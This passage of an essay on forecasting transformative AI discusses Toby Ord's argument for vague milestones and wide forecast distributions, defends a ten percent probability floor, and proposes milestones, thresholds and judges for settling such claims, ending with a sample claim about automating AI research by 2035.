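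Toby Ord thinks forecasts can be useful even without a precise milestone. In his essay for Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers below it can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and to bring cameras for the view from above it, even though the mist will thicken too gradually for them to say when they entered.

Ord's own threshold for TAI is just as loose. His examples, which could happen years apart, include AI that could take over the world, AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this kind of threshold because most plans should produce their results before it and would be badly disrupted afterwards.

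Ord mainly argues that people should spread their forecasts over many years. Well-informed experts disagree widely, so someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Many experts are also very unsure themselves. In the forecast Ord discusses, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gave an 80 percent interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord concludes that people should prepare for early arrival without abandoning slow projects. He gives TAI about a one in five chance within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value.

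This reasoning makes a ten percent floor easier to accept. Suppose someone trusts three experts equally, and one gives TAI a 30 percent chance by 2035. The average of the three forecasts is at least ten percent, even if the other two experts give it no chance. To reject the floor, a sceptic would need to be quite sure that the first expert was wrong. But the calculation works only if all three are forecasting the same event, and Ord warns readers to check this when they compare forecasts.

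Ord's defence of vagueness is more convincing for planning than for a claim that will later be judged. Someone deciding whether to write a book doesn't need to know which of his examples will come first, but a ten percent floor might hold for one of them and fail for another. Ord also says that vague terms become much less useful as the boundary approaches, and that AGI is already "getting a bit misty". An imprecise definition did less harm in 2016, when the deadline was 20 years away, than it does now.

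### Wording a floor claim

People can eventually settle a floor claim only if it has a milestone, a date, conditions, and a threshold and judge suited to the milestone. Karnofsky's 2016 claim had a milestone, a date and a fairly detailed threshold, but no judge to apply it. Conditions matter because some forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

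| Milestone | Possible threshold | Possible judge |
|---|---|---|
| TAI | AI can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that earned more than half of world wages in 2016 | A panel of labour economists |
| AGI defined by tests | One released system scores above 95 percent on a fixed version of the ten-ability test | Independent testers |
| Automation of AI research | A leading AI company could remove all its human researchers and engineers and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress | Outside reviewers with access to the company's records |
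| Explosive growth | Real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year | The World Bank's published figures |

For the automation of AI research, the full claim could read:

> As of December 2026, there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will have automated AI research by 31 December 2035. AI research counts as automated if at least one leading AI company could remove all its human researchers and engineers and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. The probability allows for war, regulation and deliberate slowdowns. Five outside reviewers with access to the company's records will decide by majority vote before the end of 2036 whether this milestone was met. They will use this definition even if the usual meaning of the term has changed.
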